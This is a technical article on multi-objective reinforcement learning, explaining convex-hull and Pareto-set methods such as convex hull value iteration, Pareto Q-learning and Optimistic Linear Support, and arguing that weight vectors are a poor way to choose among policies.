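# Convex-hull and Pareto-set methods in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and why weight vectors are a poor way to choose a policy

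## Rewards with several parts, and what counts as a best policy

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to pursue several goals at once, with a separate reward for each. The goals usually conflict. A truck that drives faster burns more fuel, and a reservoir that is full for the irrigation season is more likely to flood its shores. No single behaviour is then best for every goal, so the methods produce a collection of behaviours with different trade-offs, and someone has to choose one. Most often the user gives each goal a numerical weight, and the system runs the behaviour with the highest weighted sum of rewards. This rule is easy to state and compute, but it often picks a behaviour other than the one the user had in mind.

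### One reward, then several

Ordinary reinforcement learning models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a stochastic one draws its action at random. A policy is stationary if it depends only on the current state, not on the time step or the history. The discounted return of a run is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its expected discounted return. Because values are single numbers, any two policies can be ranked. By a classical theorem, some deterministic stationary policy does at least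 as well as every other policy.

A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) is a Markov decision process whose reward is a vector with one entry per objective. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), for example, uses objectives for safety, time and energy. The value of a policy is then a value vector, written V, that lists its expected discounted return on each objective. If one policy is safer and another is quicker, the MOMDP doesn't determine which is better. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) points out that value vectors order policies only partially, and that the missing information about priorities has to come from outside the MOMDP.

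That information takes the form of a utility function u, which turns a vector of returns into a single number saying how much a user likes it. (Applying u to the average return over many runs, or to each run before averaging, gives two different criteria, known as SER and ESR, though they agree whenever u is linear.) The simplest choice is a weighted sum,

u(V) = w·V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ,

where the weight vector w has non-negative entries that sum to one. Choosing the policy that maximises w·V is called linear scalarisation.

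A weighted sum is sometimes exactly the right measure. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine that yields several minerals, where V lists the expected kilos of each and w lists the day's prices, rescaled to sum to one. The weighted sum is then proportional to the money the ore will fetch. Most users' weights are not prices, however. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes linear weights as ubiquitous in the field, partly because they are simple to implement and partly because people can read them as the relative importance of the objectives, which is a much looser notion than a price per kilo.

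### A maze with four stashes of food

*Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) introduces the subject with a guinea pig in a maze it already knows. The maze has four stashes of food, and on each run the experimenter takes the animal out after it eats one. The reward is a vector (hay, carrot), which is (1, 0) for stash 1, (0, 1) for stash 2, (0.6, 0.6) for stash 3 and (0.7, 0.4) for stash 4. Four policies are worth discussing, one per stash, and the value vector of each is the reward at the end.

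The animals differ in taste. Chester likes only hay, so his weight vector is (1, 0). Milo likes only carrot, and Louis likes both equally. At stash 4 Chester would get 0.7, Milo 0.4 and Louis 0.55, but each can do better elsewhere. Chester gets 1 at stash 1, Milo gets 1 at stash 2 and Louis gets 0.6 at stash 3.

To treat every possible guinea pig at once, let h be the weight on hay, so that 1 − h is the weight on carrot. Each stash then gives a straight line over h. Stash 1 is worth h, stash 2 is worth 1 − h, stash 3 is worth 0.6 whatever the weight, and stash 4 is worth 0.4 + 0.3h. Some points along the four lines:

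| Hay weight h | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stash 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Stash 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Stash 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stash 4 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Highest | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Stash 1 is best when the hay weight h is above 0.6, stash 2 when it is below 0.4, and stash 3 in between, with ties at the two boundaries. Stash 4 is never best. It comes closest at h = 0.6, where it is worth 0.58 and stashes 1 and 3 are each worth 0.6.

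The bottom row traces the upper envelope of the lines. For any MOMDP the envelope is the function

V*(w) = max over π of w·V^π,

the best weighted sum available at each weight vector. In the maze it falls from 1 to 0.6, runs flat, and climbs back to 1. Roijers and colleagues note that the envelope is always convex and piecewise linear, and both properties take only a few lines to check.

To show that V* is convex, let w = λw′ + (1 − λ)w″ with λ between 0 and 1, and let π be the best policy at w. Then V*(w) = λ(w′·V^π) + (1 − λ)(w″·V^π). No policy can exceed V* at w′ or w″, so this is at most λV*(w′) + (1 − λ)V*(w″), which makes V* convex. A user whose weights lie between those of two other users can therefore do no better than the corresponding weighted average of what those two get.

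Piecewise linearity comes from counting. A finite MOMDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and once w is fixed the problem is an ordinary MDP, so one of those policies is best. V* is therefore the highest of finitely many linear functions, and it is linear wherever one policy stays on top. With three objectives the lines become planes over a triangle of weights, but the argument is the same. (With continuous states or actions the envelope is still convex, though its flat pieces can shrink into a smooth curve.)

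### Which policies to keep

Whether stash 4 can be safely discarded depends on what the user's utility function might be. A value vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. Nothing in the maze Pareto-dominates stash 4, which has more carrot than stash 1 and more hay than stashes 2 and 3. Barrett and Narayanan write that some other location "dominates" it whatever the weights, but they use the word loosely. Every weight vector makes some other stash better, but which one depends on the weights.

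The Pareto front consists of the value vectors that no other available vector dominates, and all four stashes are on it. In this field, the convex hull consists of the policies that are best for at least one weight vector, and only stashes 1, 2 and 3 qualify. This differs slightly from the geometric convex hull. An empty fifth stash with value (0, 0) would be a corner of the geometric hull, but it is not in the hull as defined here because no sensible weighting would make it the best choice.

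Both the convex hull and the Pareto front can contain policies that no user needs. Suppose the experimenter adds a stash with reward (0.8, 0.3), halfway between stashes 1 and 3. At h = 0.6 all three score 0.6, and at every other h one of the original two beats the new one. The new stash belongs to the convex hull by definition, yet removing it leaves every user with a linear utility function just as well off. A coverage set may leave out such policies, but it still contains a best policy for every utility function in a given class. A convex coverage set does this for all linear utility functions. A Pareto coverage set keeps at least one policy for each distinct vector on the Pareto front, which is enough for every monotonically increasing utility function, meaning one that never falls when one objective rises and the others stay the same. With deterministic stationary policies, the convex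 hull and the convex coverage set are often nearly identical, and many papers use the names interchangeably. With stochastic policies, the hull can contain infinitely many policies while a finite convex coverage set still exists.

Which set to compute depends on whether the utility function is linear and whether the user will accept a stochastic policy. Roijers and colleagues analyze the combinations.

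| Utility function | Policies the user accepts | What to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weights not yet known | Any | A convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies |
| Increasing, possibly non-linear | Deterministic only | A Pareto coverage set, including non-stationary policies |
| Increasing, possibly non-linear | Stochastic as well | A convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies, plus mixtures of its members |

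An example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from D. J. White's 1982 work shows why the middle row needs non-stationary policies. It has one state and three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, always taking the third action has value (10, 10), while alternating between the first two has value of about (15.8, 14.2), which dominates it. A deterministic stationary policy can't alternate because it always takes the same action in the same state, so a search over such policies would wrongly keep the third action.

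The bottom row is more surprising. If an agent may toss a coin at the start of each run to decide which of two policies to follow, its average return lies on the line between their value vectors. Such mixtures do at least as well on average as anything else on the Pareto front, which is also why no weight reaches stash 4. The Pareto front is the most common notion of a solution in multi-objective work, yet Roijers and colleagues find that it is required only when the utility function may be non-linear and the policy must be deterministic. They give the realistic example of clinical treatment, where choosing a patient's therapy by coin toss may be unacceptable however good the averages are.

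### Why learn a set at all

Finding many policies takes more computation than finding one, so it needs a justification. Roijers and colleagues describe three scenarios in which it makes sense to keep the objectives separate.

In the *unknown weights* scenario, the weights become known only after training. One example is a public transport system that trades delays against pollution, where the operator must buy pollution credits at a price that changes daily. Computing a new plan every day may be infeasible, but the operator can compute a coverage set once and look up the best policy for each day's price.

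In the *decision support* scenario, nobody can state the weights. For example, a new train line would make the system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view, and the decision may belong to a committee whose members disagree about how much the view is worth. The algorithm only discards policies that could not be best for anyone, and people choose among the rest. Decision analysts have long worked this way because choosing between actual alternatives is easier than weighing hypothetical ones.

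In the *known weights* scenario, the user can write down the utility function, including its weights. But the function is non-linear, so combining the rewards into one number produces a problem that standard algorithms cannot handle. The output is a single policy.

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, add three more situations: the agent asks the user about preferences while it learns, the preferences drift over time, or the user reviews the chosen policy before it runs and changes their mind. The review can also change the list of objectives. For example, a city might notice that its traffic policy is bad for the air around a school and split "pollution" into two objectives.

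A weight vector selects the policy only in the first of these six situations and, sometimes, when preferences change over time. In decision support, a person looks at the value vectors and picks a policy. So one can use weights to compute a set of policies without using them to select from it. These two uses are easy to confuse because the same symbol w appears in both steps.

Most practitioners do neither. They write one scalar reward, train an agent, then adjust the numbers and retrain when they dislike something about the result. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight autonomous driving papers whose authors described their process, and all eight had tuned a linear reward by some version of this loop. Hayes and colleagues make five criticisms of this process.

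They first object that the designer tries a few weightings, stops at the first acceptable one, and never learns how much better the untried ones were. They cite two studies of a wet clutch, which must engage quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used one scalar reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several utility functions and found better policies.

They also object that the loop makes engineers guess at trade-offs that somebody else should decide, such as the government that owns the reservoir. The guessing is hard because outcomes do not change in proportion to the weights. Doubling the reward for power output, for example, does not double the power. In the maze, raising the hay weight from 0.45 to 0.55 does not change what the guinea pig does, but raising it from 0.59 to 0.61 makes it give up carrots altogether.

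Another complaint about single value functions is that they explain an agent's choices poorly. If a robot with a single value function smashes a vase, it can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With separate values, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then judge whether the estimate or the priorities were wrong. This is a good argument for keeping separate value estimates, but it does not require a set of policies, since an engineer could keep separate estimates for a single policy too.

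The last two complaints are that some preferences are not linear, so no weighted sum can express them, and that a single-reward agent must be retrained when people change their minds.

There is some direct evidence that tuning weights by hand is hard. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The reward was meant to match an expert's preferences over pairs of video clips. Five participants saw the return that their weights gave each clip, and the other six also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert. Agents trained on the finished rewards touched down on the pad in 20% of runs for the group without the score and 63% for the group with it, even though participants without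 the score had adjusted their weights about 50 times on average.

The sample is tiny, with only five people in the unaided group. The standard error in that group was also 20 percentage points, which is what you would get if one reward worked perfectly and four failed completely. Participants also could not watch a trained agent between adjustments, as they could in ordinary work. Still, they were specialists with a clear target and a reward whose features were already written, and most of the unaided ones seem to have produced rewards that failed.

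Since then, language models have taken over part of reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model proposes reward code, trains a policy on it, reads the feedback and revises the code. This addresses the complaint about manual labour more fully than the complaint about blindness. Extra rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because, the paper suggests, most of the generated rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly tune their coefficients. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed objectives, the best policy that a human or machine can reach by tuning the weights is one on the convex hull. A convex coverage set already contains a best policy for every setting of the weights that the tuner might have tried.

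### When one number is enough

Now suppose the mine will sell its whole output at prices fixed in advance. The weighted sum passes through the expectation and through the discounted sum:

w·E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] = E[w·r₁ + γ(w·r₂) + γ²(w·r₃) + …]

If the utility function is linear and its weights w are known and fixed, an agent that receives the single number w·r at every step, where r is the reward vector, maximises the right quantity. Standard algorithms apply, a deterministic stationary policy suffices, and there is no need to compute a set of alternative policies. Researchers in this debate agree on this but disagree about how often these conditions hold.

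Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal, and Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton's "Reward is Enough" (2021) treats multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply in "Scalar reward is not enough" (2021) that the scalar case is the special one, since a scalar is a vector with one entry.

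Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can rank all policies in the same order as a multi-objective goal only if the goal is equivalent to a linear weighting of the objectives. Apart from degenerate cases, such a reward therefore cannot represent strict priority orderings, maximising the lowest-scoring objective, or maximising one objective once another has passed a threshold.

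The requirement to rank all policies matters a great deal. Skalse and Abate show that if the reward only has to make one particular deterministic stationary policy optimal, some scalar reward always will. For example, a reward of 1 at stash 4 and 0 everywhere else sends the guinea pig to stash 4. But to write that reward, the designer must already know which policy they want, and they are usually trying to find that out. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter test because training rarely reaches the true optimum, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

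Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a scalar reward suffices exactly when preferences satisfy five axioms: the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and one about time. Goals with a constraint can violate the independence axiom, which says that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C. For example, a firm that wants maximum profit subject to a cap on its average emissions prefers a clean plan A to a more profitable plan B that breaks the cap. But if a coin toss decides between each plan and a very clean plan C, both tosses may meet the cap on average, and the firm then prefers the one with B because its expected profit is higher.

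One can conclude either that the firm's goal is irrational or that independence is too strong a requirement for a firm with a legal limit to respect. The theorem is consistent with both conclusions. But such caps are common in practice, and a designer who faces one cannot assume that a weighted sum is adequate.

Even when the utility function is linear, a single reward number is enough only if the weights stay fixed. Vamplew and colleagues stress that an agent with vector rewards can learn about other possible priorities while it acts on its current ones. A guinea pig that has recorded only one number for each stash doesn't know how much of it was hay, so if its tastes change, it has to run the maze again.

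## Computing every useful policy at once: convex hull value iteration and Pareto Q-learning

A guinea pig that remembered hay and carrot separately would not need that extra run. But storing the two as a vector requires changing the standard algorithms, because they work by repeatedly taking a maximum.

Value iteration is the textbook method for solving an ordinary MDP when the designer already knows its transition probabilities and rewards. For each state s and action a it stores one number, Q(s, a), which estimates the discounted return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. It then sweeps through the table many times, replacing each entry by

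Q(s, a) ← E[ r(s, a) + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and the expectation runs over the states that might come next. Each replacement is a backup. Once the numbers stop changing, the best policy takes the action with the highest Q in every state.

Most of this formula also works for vectors, since they can be added, discounted and averaged like numbers. The exception is the maximum, because neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) is larger without weights. Convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan introduced in 2008, postpones the choice by keeping every vector that would be the maximum for some weight vector and backing up the whole set.

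### Arithmetic on sets

Let H(s, a) be the set of value vectors stored for action a in state s. The algorithm needs three operations. It translates and scales a set by doing the same thing to each member:

u + bH = {u + bq : q in H}.

It prunes a set X to hull(X), which drops every vector that no linear user would miss. And it sums two sets by adding every member of one to every member of the other and pruning the result:

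H + K = hull{q + k : q in H, k in K}.

The new backup is then

H(s, a) ← E[ r(s, a) + γ hull( union over a′ of H(s′, a′) ) ].

A union followed by pruning replaces the maximum. The expectation is shorthand for scaling the set at each possible s′ by the probability of reaching s′ and summing the results. The union is over actions because the agent picks one of them, so their vectors are alternatives. Since the agent doesn't pick the next state, it needs a plan for each one, and the sum includes every combination of those plans.

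Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state X or state Y. The plans available in X have values (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those in Y have values (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0, 1). Pairing a plan in X with a plan in Y gives six combinations. If we ignore discounting and the immediate reward, each combination is worth the average of its two vectors. The last column gives the weights h on the first objective for which the combination is best.

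| Plan in X | Plan in Y | Average | Best when h is |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.6 to 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | never |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | never |
| (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.8) | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 to 0.4 |

Four vectors remain. The vector (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5 whatever the weights, while the better of (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8) always scores at least 0.55. Both plans that produce (0.5, 0.5) pursue one objective in X and the other in Y, which is not optimal under any fixed weights. Pareto pruning would still keep (0.5, 0.5), because no other vector in the table is at least as good on both objectives.

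### Why the sets are right for every weight vector

Barrett and Narayanan prove the method correct by showing that, for any fixed w, it reduces to ordinary value iteration. They examine how each part of the backup affects Q_w(s, a), the highest w·q among the vectors q in H(s, a).

Pruning leaves it alone, since the hull always retains a best vector for w. The best score in the pruned union is therefore the maximum of Q_w(s′, a′) over the actions a′. Adding r to every vector adds w·r to the best score, and multiplying every vector by γ multiplies the best score by γ. That leaves the sum over next states. Every vector from X can be paired with every vector from Y, so the best pair consists of the best vector from each, and the maximum of the sum is the sum of the maxima. Putting these together gives

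Q_w(s, a) ← E[ w·r(s, a) + γ max over a′ of Q_w(s′, a′) ],

which is ordinary value iteration with the single reward w·r. In the worked backup at equal weights, the best scores are 0.5 in X and 0.6 in Y. Their average is 0.55, the score of (0.8, 0.3).

If convex hull value iteration and ordinary value iteration start from matching tables, they agree after every sweep for every w. Convex hull value iteration therefore needs no more sweeps, though each sweep takes more computation. The user then supplies w, and in each state the agent takes the action whose set contains the vector q with the highest w·q. If the user changes w halfway through a run, the agent just continues with the new weights.

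### How large the sets get

The running time depends on the number of vectors per set, n, and the number of objectives, d. Translating or scaling a set processes each vector once. Summing two sets takes longest because it forms n² pairs before pruning them. A naive implementation multiplies the running time of ordinary value iteration by up to the order of n^(2⌊d/2⌋), where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d rounded down. With four objectives and a hundred vectors per set, this factor is around a hundred million. Faster procedures exist for two and three objectives.

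As the algorithm converges, n approaches the number of optimal policies. In the worst case, every deterministic policy is optimal for some weight vector, so n approaches |A|^|S|, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. With four actions and 20 states, that is about 1.1 trillion policies.

Barrett and Narayanan suggest several ways to reduce the computation. The simplest is to use few objectives, say five at most. Another is to compute only the part of the hull that matters for plausible weights. Requiring one weight to be non-negative halves the work on average, so requiring it of all d weights divides the work by about 2^d. They also propose storing a "witness" with each vector. If the vector is on the hull, its witness is a weight vector that makes it best. If it was discarded, its witness is a set of hull faces that enclose it. Late in training, the vectors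 barely change between sweeps, so the algorithm can check the old witnesses and rebuild the hull only when one fails.

Their test problem is a small grid in which an agent leaves home, collects either or both of two resources, and earns a reward for each one it brings back. Two of the squares hold enemies, and the agent has a 10% chance of being attacked each time it enters one. An attack gives it a penalty of 1 on a third objective and sends it home empty-handed. With a discount factor of 0.9, a detour that delays a delivery by two steps reduces the delivery's value by 19%, so crossing an enemy square can be worth the risk.

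Six policies are optimal for some non-negative weights. One fetches only the second resource and avoids both enemies. Of the three that fetch only the first resource, one avoids both enemies, one crosses an enemy square in one direction only, and one crosses it both ways. The last two fetch both resources, one crossing both enemy squares and the other crossing just one. A person could easily read six descriptions and pick one. Six is far below the worst case, but this is a single small grid, and the sets can be larger partway through the computation than at the end.

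### Weights as beliefs

The same mathematics had already appeared in work on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent cannot see the full state and acts on a belief, a probability for each possible state. Roijers and colleagues describe a translation that White and Kim published in 1980, in which only one of the objectives is real and the agent never learns which one. If the agent assigns probability wᵢ to objective i, its expected reward at each step is the weighted sum w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ. An agent that believes there is a 70% chance that only hay counts and a 30% chance that only carrot does should act like one with weights (0.7, 0.3).

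A solver that finds the best policy for every belief therefore also finds the best policy for every weight vector. Convex hull value iteration closely resembles one such solver, the witness algorithm.

Translating a MOMDP into a POMDP is rarely the efficient way to solve it, however. In the translated problem, the agent observes everything except which objective is real, and its observations never change its belief. General POMDP solvers don't exploit either fact. Infinite-horizon POMDPs are also undecidable, so no algorithm can solve all of them, whereas algorithms can compute a convex coverage set exactly for a finite MOMDP.

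### Cheaper ways to store or search

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010) avoid pairing vectors by storing the upper envelope instead of the vectors that define it. For two objectives, they store a list of knots, which are the weights at which the best vector changes, and the height of the envelope at each knot.

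In the worked backup, the envelope of X has knots at 0, 0.5 and 1, and that of Y has knots at 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. Their average can only bend where one of them does, so it is enough to merge the lists and average the heights:

| h | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope of X | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Envelope of Y | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 1 |

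The bottom row is the envelope of the four hull vectors, computed without forming any of the six combinations. For envelopes with k₁ and k₂ knots, the work grows as k₁ + k₂, compared with k₁k₂ log(k₁k₂) for the point sets. The number of knots can still grow exponentially with the number of time steps, which is tolerable in a clinical trial with a few treatment stages but not in a long task.

The method was intended for clinical trials. *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) extends it to more objectives and presents a decision aid for schizophrenia that covers symptoms, weight gain and quality of life. The aid shows the range of weights for which each treatment is best. If a patient's preferences are close to the boundary between two ranges, the two treatments are about equally good, and the doctor can choose between them on cost or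 convenience. Because patient measurements are continuous, the method estimates values by regression. The resulting functions of the weights may not be convex, in which case a convex hull could not represent them.

Another way to save work is to ignore states that the agent is unlikely to reach. Monte-Carlo tree search simulates many runs from the current state and builds a tree of the states they visit, normally storing an average return for each action. With several objectives, an average can hide the best action. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree-Search* (Painter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) shows this with a small example. One action yields (0, 4), another yields (4, 0), and a third leads to a choice between (6, 0) and (0, 6). The third is best for everyone. But if the simulated runs split evenly between its two outcomes, its average is (3, 3), and a user who cares only about the second objective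 would choose the first action and get 4 instead of 6. The paper's method therefore stores a set of vectors at each node and updates it much as convex hull value iteration does.

Each simulated run also draws a random weight vector and favors actions that score well under it, so that the search explores every trade-off. With a budget of 25,000 backups, this search recovered more of the coverage set than convex hull value iteration did on treasure-hunting grids with 40 or more columns. On a 30-column grid without the backup limit, convex hull value iteration found the full set first. So tree search seems better when there isn't enough computation to finish the exact method, though the evidence comes from one family of grids with three to five runs per setting.

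### Keeping the whole Pareto front

Everything so far assumes a linear utility function. Some users, though, care only about the objective with the lower average return and won't accept a coin toss. In the worked backup, such a user's favourite is (0.5, 0.5), which hull pruning removed. The agent also can't find it by taking the user's favourite vector in each state, because in Y that vector is (0.6, 0.6), and combining it with either plan in X leaves one objective at 0.3. The proof's step of splitting the maximum of a sum into a sum of maxima fails for this utility function, so the algorithm has to carry all the undominated vectors back to the start and choose there.

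D. J. White's 1982 algorithm computes the Pareto set by backing up sets of value vectors and removing dominated ones. These sets can become very large. In White's one-state example, each sequence of the actions worth (3, 0) and (0, 3) gives a different vector. For sequences of equal length, the two entries add up to the same total, so none of these vectors dominates another. After t backups, the Pareto set holds at least 2^t vectors, or over a million for t = 20, while the convex hull never needs more than two.

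White noted that a modest number of backups may give an acceptable approximation, but Roijers and colleagues consider the approach feasible only for small problems. Their survey lists several ways to limit the growth. One method discards policies that take different actions on different visits to the same state, and another accepts any set within ε of the true front on every objective. Learning versions of convex hull value iteration also delete vectors close to others, since even hulls can keep growing when the agent learns from samples.

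When the survey appeared in 2013, its authors knew of no method that used value functions to learn a Pareto coverage set from experience. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014) introduced one, Pareto Q-learning, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*. It works on tasks that end and does not require the transition probabilities in advance.

Ordinary Q-learning doesn't need them either. After each step it moves Q(s, a) a little way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), so that random variation averages out over many visits. With sets, if H(s, a) holds five vectors and the next state offers seven, it isn't obvious which old vector should move towards which new one. Matching vectors by label is difficult because the sets keep changing as the agent tries new actions and early estimates flip between dominated and undominated. Each time a label disappears, learning for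 that vector has to start again.

Van Moffaert and Nowé get around this by storing two things separately: R(s, a), the average immediate reward, and N(s, a), the set of undominated vectors available from the next state. Whenever the agent needs the full set, it computes

H(s, a) = R(s, a) + γN(s, a).

Only R, a single vector, is averaged over samples. On each visit the agent overwrites N with the current set from the next state, so it never has to match old vectors with new ones. If an action can lead to several states, the agent stores a reward and a set for each and weights them by how often each state has followed, as the worked backup did with equal chances. These frequencies are estimates of the transition probabilities, so the paper's description of the method as "model-free" is not strictly accurate. The paper gives an informal argument that the sets converge, but no proof.

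### Choosing actions and keeping to a plan

A learning agent also has to decide which actions to try, and it can't just favour the highest value because each action has a set of value vectors. Van Moffaert and Nowé test three rules. Under the first, the agent prefers the action whose set has the largest hypervolume, which is the area or volume between the vectors and a reference point chosen to be worse than all of them. For the four hull vectors in the worked backup and a reference point of (0, 0), the hypervolume is 0.39, and adding (0.5, 0.5) raises it to 0.43. Under the second, the agent pools the vectors of all actions, removes the dominated ones, and prefers the action with the most vectors left. Under the third, it picks at random among the actions that have at least one vector left after the same filtering.

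The random rule did best in the end. The other two rules rank actions that are incomparable, so the agent keeps choosing the same ones and stops updating some of its other estimates.

Following a chosen policy is harder with a Pareto set than with a convex hull, where w determines the agent's action in every state. The user picks a return vector from the Pareto set at the start, and the agent has to work out which actions produce it. It can't just take any locally undominated action, because a series of such actions can combine parts of different good policies and end up with a return that another policy dominates.

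Storing R and N separately helps here as well. In an undiscounted example from the paper, the first action earns (0.2, 0) and leads to a state with three options, worth (0.9, 0.5), (2.0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6). If the user wants (2.2, 0.4) in total, the agent still needs (2.0, 0.4) after the first step, so it takes the second option. In general, the agent subtracts the immediate reward from the target, divides by γ, and looks for the result among the next state's options.

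With random transitions or unfinished estimates, there may be no exact match, so Van Moffaert and Nowé have the agent choose the closest vector. In their stochastic test, the average return approached the chosen vector over about a hundred repetitions. But the closest vector can be the wrong choice if the agent hasn't stored how the target was built. In the worked backup, for example, (0.5, 0.5) requires (1, 0) in X and (0, 1) in Y, or the reverse. An agent that looks for the vector nearest to (0.5, 0.5) finds (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally close in X, and chooses (0.6, 0.6) in Y. Its average return is then (0.8, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.8), which are reasonable outcomes but not the one the user picked. To avoid this, the agent must store a separate target for each possible next state.

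### Measured results

The main benchmark is Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine loses a point per move and more distant treasures are worth more. It has ten treasures, with one Pareto-optimal policy for each. Van Moffaert and Nowé compared their method with algorithms that solve one weighted problem at a time, using ten evenly spaced weight vectors for those algorithms.

Linear weights found only the two extremes, the nearest treasure and the farthest, for a hypervolume of 768. Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted distance from an ideal point, reached 957, although it is not guaranteed to converge in this setting. Pareto Q-learning learned more slowly at first but eventually overtook both, and with the random rule it found all ten policies. No linear method could have selected the other eight policies, because they are not on the convex hull, so the comparison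 shows that linear scalarisation and Pareto Q-learning compute different sets. Whether the extra eight are worth having depends on the user's utility function and on whether it is acceptable to choose between policies by coin toss.

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) repeated the comparison with tuned settings and a standard software library. They averaged over ten trials and used 11 weight vectors for the scalarised methods.

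| Concave Deep Sea Treasure | Linear weights | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning | True front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies found | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Hypervolume | 777.66 | 779.28 | 801.82 | 801.84 |

Pareto Q-learning also levelled off after about 60,000 steps, compared with 150,000 for the others. Judged only by the published hypervolumes, the methods look nearly equivalent. Linear weights missed eight of the ten policies and still scored 97% of the maximum, because the reference point is −50 on the time objective and no optimal policy scores below about −9. Most of the measured area is therefore a rectangle that any method gets credit for once it finds the farthest treasure. With the reference point at −10, the two policies that linear weights found would score about 58%.

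Shah and Jeewa also observed that the scalarised methods often found a good policy during training and later lost it. They treat this as a weakness of scalarisation, but saving a copy of each undominated policy when it was found would solve most of the problem.

Their second environment, Four-Room, has three objectives and many more states. With 64 weight vectors, the linear method found 12 distinct solutions and Chebyshev found 9, according to their results table (their discussion says 14 and 11), so most of the training runs were redundant. They recommend moving towards methods that learn the whole set in one run. But they could not run Pareto Q-learning on Four-Room, because it stores a set for every state-action pair and Four-Room has too many pairs.

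## Finding the set one policy at a time

Large problems have too many state-action pairs to store a set of vectors for each, so some methods keep sets out of the learning algorithm. They fix a weight vector, solve the resulting ordinary MDP with any standard algorithm, record the policy's value vector, and repeat with other weights. Roijers (2015), in *Efficient Methods for Multi-Objective Decision-Theoretic Planning*, calls this the outer loop approach, because the multi-objective part is a loop around a single-objective solver. Convex hull value iteration is an inner loop method, because it handles sets of vectors inside every backup. An advantage of the outer loop approach is that it benefits directly from any improvement in single-objective solvers.

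The difficulty is choosing the weight vectors. An even grid wastes training on duplicate policies, as Shah and Jeewa found on Four-Room. It can also miss a policy that is best only for a narrow range of weights, and the omission would not be visible in the results.

### Optimistic Linear Support

Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2015), in *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-Objective Coordination*, describe an algorithm that avoids both problems, Optimistic Linear Support (OLS). It adapts a method that Hsien-Te Cheng devised for POMDPs in 1988, and it works as follows:

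1. Solve the problem at the extreme weight vectors, which put all the weight on one objective, and store the value vectors of the resulting policies.
2. Draw the upper envelope of the stored vectors and find its corner weights, where the best stored vector changes.
3. For each corner weight, calculate the largest improvement that an undiscovered policy could still bring.
4. Solve the problem at the corner with the largest possible improvement. If this gives a new vector, store it and update the corners.
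5. Repeat until no unsolved corner has a possible improvement above a chosen tolerance ε, which may be zero.

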